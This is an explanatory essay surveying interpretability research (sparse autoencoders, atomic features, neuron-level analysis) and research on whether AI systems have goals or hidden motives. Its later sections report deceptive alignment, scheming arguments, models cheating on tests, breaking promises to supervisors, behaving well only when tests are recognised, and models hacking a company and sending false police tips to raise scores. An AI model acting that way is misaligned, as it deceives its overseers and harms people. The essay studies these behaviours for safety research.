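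If activations are sums of a few items from a long list, mathematicians already have tools for recovering the list. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) uses identifiability theory to argue that networks trained to classify things recover the underlying variables up to a linear transformation, which means the variables may be mixed together in fixed proportions. The paper then argues that sparse coding can unmix them if only a few are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders apply sparse coding to language models. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* traces them to a 2022 report by Sharkey and two papers from 2023.

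The early results were encouraging. In one small network with 512 neurons, researchers found a feature that seemed to represent God. But Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025, such a feature might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and teams mapping the same model were getting different results.

### The weak and strong hypotheses

The claim that features are directions has a weak version, that networks represent many variables as directions, and a strong version, that they represent everything that way. Probes and steering experiments support the weak version well. Some researchers have hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. This plan can work only if the strong version is true and each feature has one meaning that people can understand.

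We have good reason to doubt the strong version. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions rated it highest. One of the program's variables records the choice, but perhaps none records the reason, in which case someone with a complete list of the variables would still not know why the program chose that move.

Even a variable with its own direction may be hard to interpret. For instance, a procedure that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the text the model is reading. Researchers would have to understand the procedure before they could understand the counter.

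A longer list of features isn't always better. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six variables. A large autoencoder might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". A large enough one could learn a separate feature for every text in its training data, which would reproduce the activations perfectly without explaining them.

None of this is evidence against the weak version. But an autoencoder can only find directions, so finding a million interpretable ones would not show that a network contains nothing else.

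### Runs that disagree

If an autoencoder finds features that are really there, retraining it from different random starting weights should find them again. But in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, differing only in their starting weights, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites this result.

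Lim and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model. They trained three autoencoders at a time, each with 8,192 features, on the same texts in the same order. They compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They called a feature stable if both of the other autoencoders had a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. When the autoencoders could use 64 features at once, 64 per cent of features were stable. The figure was 56 per cent with 128 features at once and 3 per cent with 256.

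A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so matched directions can still differ a good deal. But the matches aren't luck, because no pair reached 0.7 when the researchers rotated one of the lists at random. Matched features were also active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90 in the runs with 64 or 128 items.

Features also change when researchers use a larger autoencoder. In one autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic researchers found a single broad feature for San Francisco. In a larger one, with 34 million features, they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If broad features keep splitting into narrower ones as autoencoders grow, the features researchers report depend on the size they chose.

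Both problems might arise because there is no correct list of features, or because there is one but each autoencoder finds only part of it.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out what should happen if the second explanation is right. They assume that

f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is a text and f(x) is the list of d numbers by which the model represents it. A is a table of M directions, one for each feature, and z(x) specifies how active each feature is. Written out, the equation is

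f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

No activity is negative, and at most K features are active on any text. For a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, the active features might include tennis, each player's name and events in England. M is much larger than d, as superposition requires.

The theory also requires that different combinations of features give clearly different representations. For every list of numbers v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

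‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and γ is a fixed positive number. The limit is 2K because two texts with K features each can differ in up to 2K of them.

Suppose someone proposes a rival list with m directions, of which at most k are active at once, and it also reproduces every representation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that the rival must be the original list in a different order if any of these conditions holds:

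- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

So no exact rival list can use fewer active features per text, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. The paper compares this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement could save a word by naming the pair. But to describe a tree by itself, they would need two words, the name of the pair and a word for "without the pavement".

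The theorem doesn't rule out every other list of features, since a longer one may also fit. It also assumes richness, which means that every set of K features must occur together on some input, at sufficiently varied strengths. With 100,000 features and 64 active at once, there are about 10²³¹ such sets. Many could never occur, such as those that include jazz but not music, because a text about jazz is also about music. Peng and colleagues prove separately that for families of features related in this way, the set of texts that activate each feature is still unique, although the directions are no longer strictly unique.

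A computer has checked the proofs, so any dispute is about the assumptions. The theorem identifies the features only for someone who already has an exact description of a model, and nobody does. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for autoencoders that are too short and only approximate. If p is how often a feature is active, an autoencoder with m items should recover the feature when

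p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. The autoencoder must allow the right number of active items, and no two features may always occur together.

Short lists should therefore contain the most common features, and longer lists should keep these and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, because if a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the list's length. A list four times as long is then guaranteed to contain only twice as many. In simulations, the autoencoders recovered far more features than the guarantee requires. The principle also fits the earlier experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders found almost none of the rare features in artificial activations.

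### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from the recovery principle:

- Many features in a short list should reappear in every longer one.
- Autoencoders trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- Long lists should contain broad features as well as the narrow ones into which they seemed to split.

They tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which search engines, for example, can use to find similar texts. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 items. Like Lim and colleagues, they counted a similarity of 0.7 as a match.

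| Items in the list | Matched in a second run (Gemini) | Matched in every longer list (Gemini) | Matched in every longer list (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 55% | 49% | 39% |

The list of 4,096 directions had the strongest result, with about 70 per cent of them appearing in all five longer lists. For the list of 32,768, the share was smaller, even though there were only two longer lists to match. The theory can explain this, because a longer list includes more of the rare features that autoencoders recover unreliably. In the larger autoencoders, common features were much more likely than rare ones to reappear. But nearly half the directions in the list of 32,768 had no match even in a second run on the same data.

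To test the second prediction, the team trained autoencoders with 16,384 items on five collections of text. In one pair of collections, one held datasets built from Wikipedia and the other held datasets that were not. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched, depending on the model and the pair. The team compared this with principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, each at right angles to the others. At most 15 per cent of these matched, with a median of 1 per cent. This comparison is easy to beat, since principal components are known to depend heavily on the data.

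The third prediction concerns splitting, which Peng and colleagues explain by comparing the directions in short lists to molecules, which combine several atomic features. Suppose a model has features for pets, cats and dogs, and every text about a cat or a dog also activates "pet".

| Items available | What the autoencoder learns | Item active for all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in | yes |
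| 2 | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | no |
| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | yes |

The broad feature should vanish and then return as autoencoders get larger. The researchers tested this on features that detect the first letters of words. With 512 items, the best detector for words beginning with "a" detected 96 per cent of words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 items it detected 24 per cent, and with 131,072 items 95 per cent. The autoencoders with at least 65,536 items were the best at finding both broad and narrow categories for cities and biological species too.

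However, only 32 items could be active at a time in the shorter lists, compared with 128 in the longest. When the researchers allowed 128 in every list, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active items rather than from the list's length. The molecular account is compatible with either cause, so the result doesn't refute it, but the return of the broad features is less striking than it first seems.

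### How much the results support

If hardly any features had survived from one list to the next, that would have been strong evidence against the theory, and many researchers expected a result close to that. But Peng and colleagues devised the theory partly to reconcile atomic features with disagreements that had already been reported, and they acknowledge that their predictions are consistent with earlier results. The theory also doesn't predict how many features should persist, because nobody knows C or the true frequencies, so 40 per cent would have fitted it about as well as 70 per cent.

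The team's simulations suggest what to expect when atomic features certainly exist. The team generated artificial data from 4,096 known features, with eight active at a time, and trained autoencoders that also allowed eight. When features were compared by when they were active, 94 to 96 per cent persisted in all longer lists, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. For the embedding models, the figures for lists of 4,096 were 60 and 66 per cent. This gap doesn't refute the theory, because real data are messier and nobody knows the right number of active items, but it leaves open the possibility that much of what the autoencoders find is not atomic.

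Peng and colleagues compared their autoencoders with principal components and with a method that clusters texts, but not with autoencoders trained on a model with random weights. That control matters because autoencoder features in random networks mostly follow particular words. Words recur in any large collection of text, so two autoencoders might agree about them even if the model had learned nothing. Their agreement would then be evidence about language rather than about what the model learned in training.

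Both models are also embedding models, which produce a single summary of a text. The paper suggests testing the activations inside language models next. Lim and colleagues' results show that conditions there may be less favourable. Pythia-70m has 512 numbers at the layer they studied. With 256 of the 8,192 directions active at once, the uniqueness theorem would need any 512 of them to be clearly independent. That is about the most that 512 numbers could allow, so it is not surprising that the runs disagreed.

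### The case for neurons

Autoencoders are worth the trouble only if neurons are poor units of description, which Cammarata now denies. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

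He explains most apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to words with "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

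The second example is good evidence, because Cammarata had a description first and the puzzling cases then turned out to fit it. The first shows why Neel Nanda thinks the standard is too loose, since a chain of associations can link almost any collection of texts. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda still thinks several of the examples look like neurons with more than one meaning. A fairer test would be to give a written description of a neuron to someone who has not seen its activations, and measure how well they predict its response to new texts. The same person could then make predictions from descriptions of autoencoder features.

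Other evidence for neurons doesn't depend on judging what counts as one meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, describe the model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. When the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and the team could change the answer by steering them.

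Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tie each concept to a range of a neuron's activation, so that one neuron can serve different concepts at different strengths. Changing only the relevant range let them manipulate a concept with much less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron. If each neuron served only one concept, switching it off should have done little harm to the others.

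*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) also treats neurons as mixtures, but separates them without running the model. The method compares a neuron's weights with every word in the model's vocabulary. For a neuron with one clear meaning, a few words stand out and the rest score close to zero, so the method looks for combinations of weights with this pattern. Autoencoders learn from activations on a particular collection of texts. This method uses no texts, so an error caused by the choice of texts could not affect both.

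Researchers may disagree partly because they are looking at different parts of a network. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, does not expect one tool to suffice. He regards MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other methods for attention and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. If he is right, Cammarata's neurons could be good units in the MLP layers while superposition remains the right account of the residual stream.

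The right unit may also be larger than a direction. Goodfire's researchers have found small groups of dimensions that belong together, such as one in a vision model that represents a rabbit, with its ears in one place and its face in another. Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce such shapes. The Gemini model's representations of the days of the year form a ring, and they recovered similar structure from the activity of just twelve features related to months. They chose those features by exploring the data, so the result shows that the two descriptions are compatible, not that the atomic one is better.

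### A number for features

The agreement about features is much weaker evidence than the agreement about Avogadro's number. Perrin's thirteen values of N came from methods as different as counting grains and collecting helium. Most of the matches between autoencoders are more like his repeating the grain counts with a different resin, mastic instead of gamboge. They show that a result holds when the texts or the length of the feature list change. But every autoencoder is built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, and repeating the method cannot expose an error in that assumption.

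The closest thing to a second method is a comparison between the two embedding models, although the researchers used the same method and almost the same texts for both. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, treated shared features across models as a separate prediction. In the later version, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features (8 per cent) in the longest Gemini list had a counterpart in the Nemotron list that was active on much the same texts, with a correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, 21 per cent had one. The shared features include some surprisingly specific ones, such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs.

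There is good reason to believe the weak hypothesis and to rely on autoencoders to suggest features that researchers can test. The atomic theory is well worth pursuing, but the evidence does not yet justify believing that a network has one correct list of features, and there is even less reason to believe that such a list would be complete.

To get closer to Perrin's kind of evidence, researchers need a quantity that several methods can measure. The total number of features, M, is a poor candidate because longer lists keep revealing rarer features. The number active at once, K, is a better one. Under the atomic theory, K has a definite value, and choosing the wrong one should have detectable effects. If an autoencoder allows too few active items, related directions overlap because they share a parent feature. Among the Gemini detectors for words beginning with "a", the median similarity fell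 from 0.14 to 0.01 when researchers moved from 32,768 items with 64 active to 131,072 with 128 active. If an autoencoder allows too many active items, separate runs may stop agreeing, as they did on Pythia-70m.

Researchers could therefore estimate K for one layer of one model in three ways. The first estimate would be the smallest number at which related directions stop overlapping, and the second would be the number at which separate runs agree best. The third should come from a method that doesn't use autoencoders, such as counting how many directions found from the weights alone are needed to reproduce the model's output on a typical text. K would have to be an average over texts of similar length, since a short question presumably involves fewer features than a page of history. Estimates as close as 90, 100 and 120 would be hard to explain without something like atomic features, while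 estimates of 30, 100 and 2,000 would mean that at least one of the assumptions behind them was wrong.

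## Claims that AI systems have goals, search or hidden motives

Researchers first used features to describe activations they could already record, but they made claims about goals before there was any network to which those claims clearly applied. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors reasoned from how training works to what future networks might contain. If they are right, their claims matter more for safety than any claim about a single feature, because a system with its own goal might behave well only while people are checking.

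### Learned optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't compare options. The training procedure is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that reduce a network's errors. They asked when training would make the network itself an optimiser too.

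A network that has to solve many different mazes can't store a route for each. A general method of finding routes takes up less room and also works on new mazes, so training on varied and difficult tasks may favour it. But training checks only what the network does. If every training maze has a green sign at the exit, a network that searches for green signs does as well as one that searches for exits, and their behaviour won't reveal the difference until someone moves the sign. The paper also gives reasons why search might not appear, such as limits on computing time, which favour quick rules of thumb.

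The most worrying case is what the paper calls deceptive alignment. Suppose a network has a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, knows what its trainers want, and expects that it will eventually no longer be at risk of being changed. It then has a reason to behave well for now, whatever its goal is. Good behaviour in training would be poor evidence against this possibility, because a deceptive network would also be expected to behave well.

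### Conclusions without the details

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies long-term risks from AI, argued in 2023 that some conclusions don't depend on how a network works inside. An AI that spends years developing a cancer cure will meet obstacles nobody foresaw, and it can succeed only if it keeps finding ways round them. Soares calls this pattern of behaviour "wanting", so by his definition a system that can reliably do such work wants things, whatever its mechanism.

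Engineers sometimes reason this way when they reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without inspecting its gears. Ostwald could likewise predict the direction of a chemical reaction without mentioning atoms. But many measurements had already supported the laws of thermodynamics, and Soares's principle has no such record. The principle also needs limits, as the Go program KataGo shows. KataGo overcomes the obstacles that the best human players create and beats them, yet it does nothing to stop anyone switching it off.

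Soares could fairly reply that KataGo's obstacles are all on the board, which restricts his conclusion to systems that plan about the world in general, including the people who run them. The conclusion also leaves open what goals such a system would have. Soares expects them to be bad, because he thinks training produces a jumble of goals that merely correlated with success, but that needs a separate argument.

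### Names that carry conclusions

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in 2024 that words such as "goal", "optimiser" and "reward" smuggle in conclusions. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a network's actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in weights = η × R × ∇ log P(action)

where η is a small constant, R the score, and the last term the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable. R only determines the size and sign of the change. Nothing in the rule implies that the network wants R, or has any idea that R exists. But because researchers call R the reward, it is easy to picture the network as an animal working for treats. Turner had argued in 2022 that trained networks would not, in general, pursue reward for its own sake.

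The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

One reply is to keep the words but define them more narrowly. In Redwood Research's account, an AI has a reward-seeking motivation if it favours actions that it believes will lead to high reward. This definition describes the AI's inputs and outputs, and doesn't require any part of the network to be structured like a motive or a belief. *Physics of RL* turns Turner's objection into a research question by asking when we should expect training to select for reasoning about reward, and when for habits that earn reward without it. Turner is right that the word "reward" proves nothing, but his objection is weaker against a claim that specifies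 what to measure.

### Counting possible goals

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether advanced AI systems would behave well in training in order to gain power later, which he called scheming. He put the probability at about 25 per cent. One of his arguments was that many more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it want exactly what its developers want. Both kinds of goal lead to good behaviour in training, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith did not assume that every goal was equally likely, but he thought the argument deserved some weight.

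Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network is trained on 900 of the 1,024 possible cases in a task with ten yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁴ functions that get those 900 right, and on average they get half of the other 124 wrong. Real networks often do far better, so counting functions gives the wrong prediction. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network has a separate place for a goal that training could fill with any goal.

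Hubinger answered that a sound argument should not count functions. It should count settings of the weights, or programs weighted by their simplicity, and this predicts that networks will generalise. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its chance of being learned. A million scheming goals that each need 20 more bits than the intended goal then have a combined weight of

10⁶ × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.95

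relative to the intended goal, so the chances are about even. If they need only 10 more bits each, they outweigh it by nearly 1,000 to one. Hubinger's reply rescues the form of the argument, but nobody has measured these lengths, so the count gives no usable probability.

The count also leaves out what a model learned earlier. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports that researchers trained two identical models on the same preferences between cheeses. Beforehand, one had read documents that attributed those preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. The cheese examples fitted either motive, and the earlier documents determined which one the model generalised from. This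 is some evidence that developers can influence a model's motives, although the team did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

### The dispute over falsifiability

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that AI systems trained by anything like current methods would acquire strange preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone in pursuit of them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu called this argument closer to theology than to science in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI.

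Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about deep learning should predict something about today's systems, though they don't demand a dangerous superintelligence as proof. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists misbehaviour by existing models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits "human drives" better. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as something training taught the models to display, since the same reasoning could cast suspicion on any kind act, such as a colleague bringing home-made cookies to the office.

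Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence that a model has a dangerous goal also has to count a long clean record as evidence against it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has such a goal, and that it misbehaves in 10 per cent of tests if it does and 2 per cent if it doesn't. One instance of misbehaviour raises the probability to 68 per cent. One clean test lowers it only to 28 per cent, but 50 independent clean tests lower it to 0.6 per cent. Good behaviour can be discounted only if the model behaves well because it recognises the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did.

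Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them wanting other things, such as ice cream. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. Someone raised where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems as AI systems gradually become more capable, as engineers did with cars and planes.

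A supporter reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers replied. One argued that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems, so a lack of examples today proves little. This is a good reason to pursue the theory, and perhaps to take precautions against an improbable but severe danger, but it is a poor reason to believe the theory because it also explains away any lack of evidence. Another reader pointed out that preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences could be a disaster. This reply is strong because the danger remains even if Barnett and colleagues are right about human drives.

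Barnett and colleagues had named sycophancy and cheating for reward as the most plausible risks, and events in 2026 partly supported them. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that AI models had hacked a company, meddled with government data and sent the police a false tip about a homicide, all to raise their scores on tests. Nobody had asked the models to do these things, but this behavior fell far short of a plot against humanity.

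### Four claims

People often argue about whether an AI "has goals", which can mean several things. The table separates four claims, using the example of a model that tries to please whatever is grading it.

| Claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tendency | It does what the grader rewards even when the user wants something else | Its behaviour stays the same when it comes to believe that the grader rewards the opposite |
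| Internal variable | A pattern of activations represents what the grader wants and drives the behaviour | Changing the pattern has no more effect than changing a random one |
| Explicit search | It works out where several actions would lead and picks the one that should score best | Disrupting its information about later steps does not affect its choice |
| Stable goal | It pursues the grader's approval in unfamiliar settings too, by whatever means are available | What it pursues changes with the setting or the wording |

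Claims that an AI system has goals, uses search or has hidden motives each need their own evidence. A tendency can come from hundreds of separate habits with no shared variable behind them. A variable can drive behaviour without any search, as the temperature reading in a thermostat does. A chess program searches millions of positions but has no aims outside chess.

### Tendencies and the variables behind them

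Plenty of evidence now supports claims about tendencies. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios recorded by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, while several other companies' models cheated in at least 10 per cent. Some tendencies are harder to notice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models can learn to appear safe only in situations that look like tests, and that their ordinary performance scores sometimes stay the same or improve as such shortcuts become more common.

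Researchers have also found internal variables that drive particular tendencies. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes how researchers compare examples with and without a trait, such as sycophancy, to find an internal variable that turns it up or down. Booth describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. After ordinary training, the models opened the file almost every time. Goodfire then penalised them whenever a probe detected signs of cheating in their activations, and says that this sharply reduced the cheating. The models were about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Training against a probe could also teach a network to cheat in ways the probe misses.

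A variable that looks like a network's goal may only partly determine what the network does. In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always near the top right corner during training. They found eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by editing them. But the network also tended to head for the top right corner, and whether it favoured the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context.

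Such targets can also change during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only after further training. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have pursued something that was only correlated with what its trainers rewarded, as Hubinger and colleagues had feared.

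### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

The best evidence for search comes from networks that play games. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero without the separate search procedure the program normally uses, so the network picked each move in a single pass. They chose puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position with a different best move, then copied the network's activations from that position into its run on the original, one square at a time. Most squares had little effect on the current move it chose, but the square the player would move to on the following turn, after the opponent's reply, often had a large effect.

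A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. Diogo Cruz reported in 2025 that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, although this varies a lot between positions.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so it helps to plan ahead. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind found that a network trained on Sokoban solved more levels when given extra computing steps before its first move. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found the same effect in 2024 in a network of 1.29 million weights. They noticed that in complicated positions, the network walked in circles to give itself time to compute. They could read its future moves from its activations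 and change those moves by editing the activations. After they modified the network, it also solved levels much larger than the 10 × 10 grids it was built for.

Later work showed how the plans form. Thomas Bush and colleagues found in 2025 that the network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues then identified the weights that extend the routes, and found that activation strength works like a score that determines which branch survives and when the network backtracks. They also found differences from textbook search, such as that the network handles each box separately and each layer keeps its own version of the plan.

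This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, so the claim that training can produce search now has evidence as well as argument behind it. The claim could have failed the tests, because extra computing steps might not have helped and editing the plan might not have changed the moves. But the scores are about boxes and squares, and nobody has shown that the network has an objective it could apply elsewhere. The evidence for language models is weaker, and the example of Claude planning its rhymes does not show as much.

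### Which side a model takes

Hubinger's worry about green signs and exits also applies to language models. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is a good grade, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

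They could not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. So they trained one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers a certain feature and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the grader gap as

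gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the feature when the other authority prefers it)

The comparison matters because documents about a feature might make a model use it more often for other reasons, such as having just read about it. Both copies read about both options, so such effects should largely cancel out.

The team applied the method to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then turns out to need the tool to finish its task.

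| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise at about the same rate before it read any documents, so the documents mattered mainly when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. Those documents made the model much more honest.

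The researchers also measured harmless preferences, such as which of two ways to write a loop, across 14 sets of programming tasks. The average gap rose during training when one of the two authorities was the grader and stayed fairly flat when neither was. This rules out growing deference to authority in general. But the same pattern could appear if the model had slightly favoured the grader all along and later versions absorbed the documents better, so it is worth checking how firmly each version holds its new beliefs as well as how it behaves.

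The team validated the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap for each copy favoured the authority it had been trained to please. Another version of the model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

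This is good evidence of a tendency that grew during o3's training, but weaker evidence for an internal variable. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Their experiment changes those beliefs by retraining the model, but doesn't locate them in its activations. Other work has begun to examine activations. The shorter account by Højmark and colleagues cites Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

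The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Both results could be right if reward-seeking requires a more capable model or more training, but anyone who offers this explanation should predict which other models will show the effect.

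### Why a trait spreads

Højmark and colleagues expect more training to increase reward-seeking, because tracking the grader scores well in many different tasks. Other researchers have tried to put such reasoning into equations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the probability that a model gives each possible answer. Let s measure how much of some trait an answer shows, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. If the trait score of each answer stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

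ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance is positive if training favours answers that have the trait, for whatever reason. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are sycophantic, and a training step multiplies the probability of each sycophantic answer by 1.3 and of every other answer by 0.925. The sycophantic share rises by 6 points to 0.20 × 1.3 = 26 per cent, even if the grader does not assess sycophancy.

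Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, and training rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the final tests. The equation tracked the change closely, but it follows from the definition of an average, so it was bound to fit if the team estimated its terms well. It describes how a trait spread but doesn't explain why training favoured answers with that trait.

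In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments they used to make only in words (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). The team checked the framework on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

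A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or through a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. The general strategy starts out a million times rarer. Each training step multiplies the odds of whatever succeeded by 1.02, and there are 1,000 steps, divided equally among the environments. A local habit grows only during its own environment's share of the steps, while the general strategy grows during all of them. With D environments, the odds of the general strategy against a local habit end up as

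10⁻⁶ × 1.02^(1,000 × (1 − 1/D))

| Environments | General strategy against local habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 50 |
| 4 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 55 to 1 |

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which greater variety can make reward-seeking dominant no matter how rare it was at first.

The example assumes that working out what the grader rewards is a single strategy, so success in one environment strengthens it in all of them. If a network learned it separately in each environment, the advantage would disappear. The prediction therefore relies on the claim that different tasks share a variable inside the network. Researchers could test it by training copies of a model on 5, 50 and 500 environments with the same total computation and measuring the grader gap in each. If the gap stayed the same, the prediction would be wrong.

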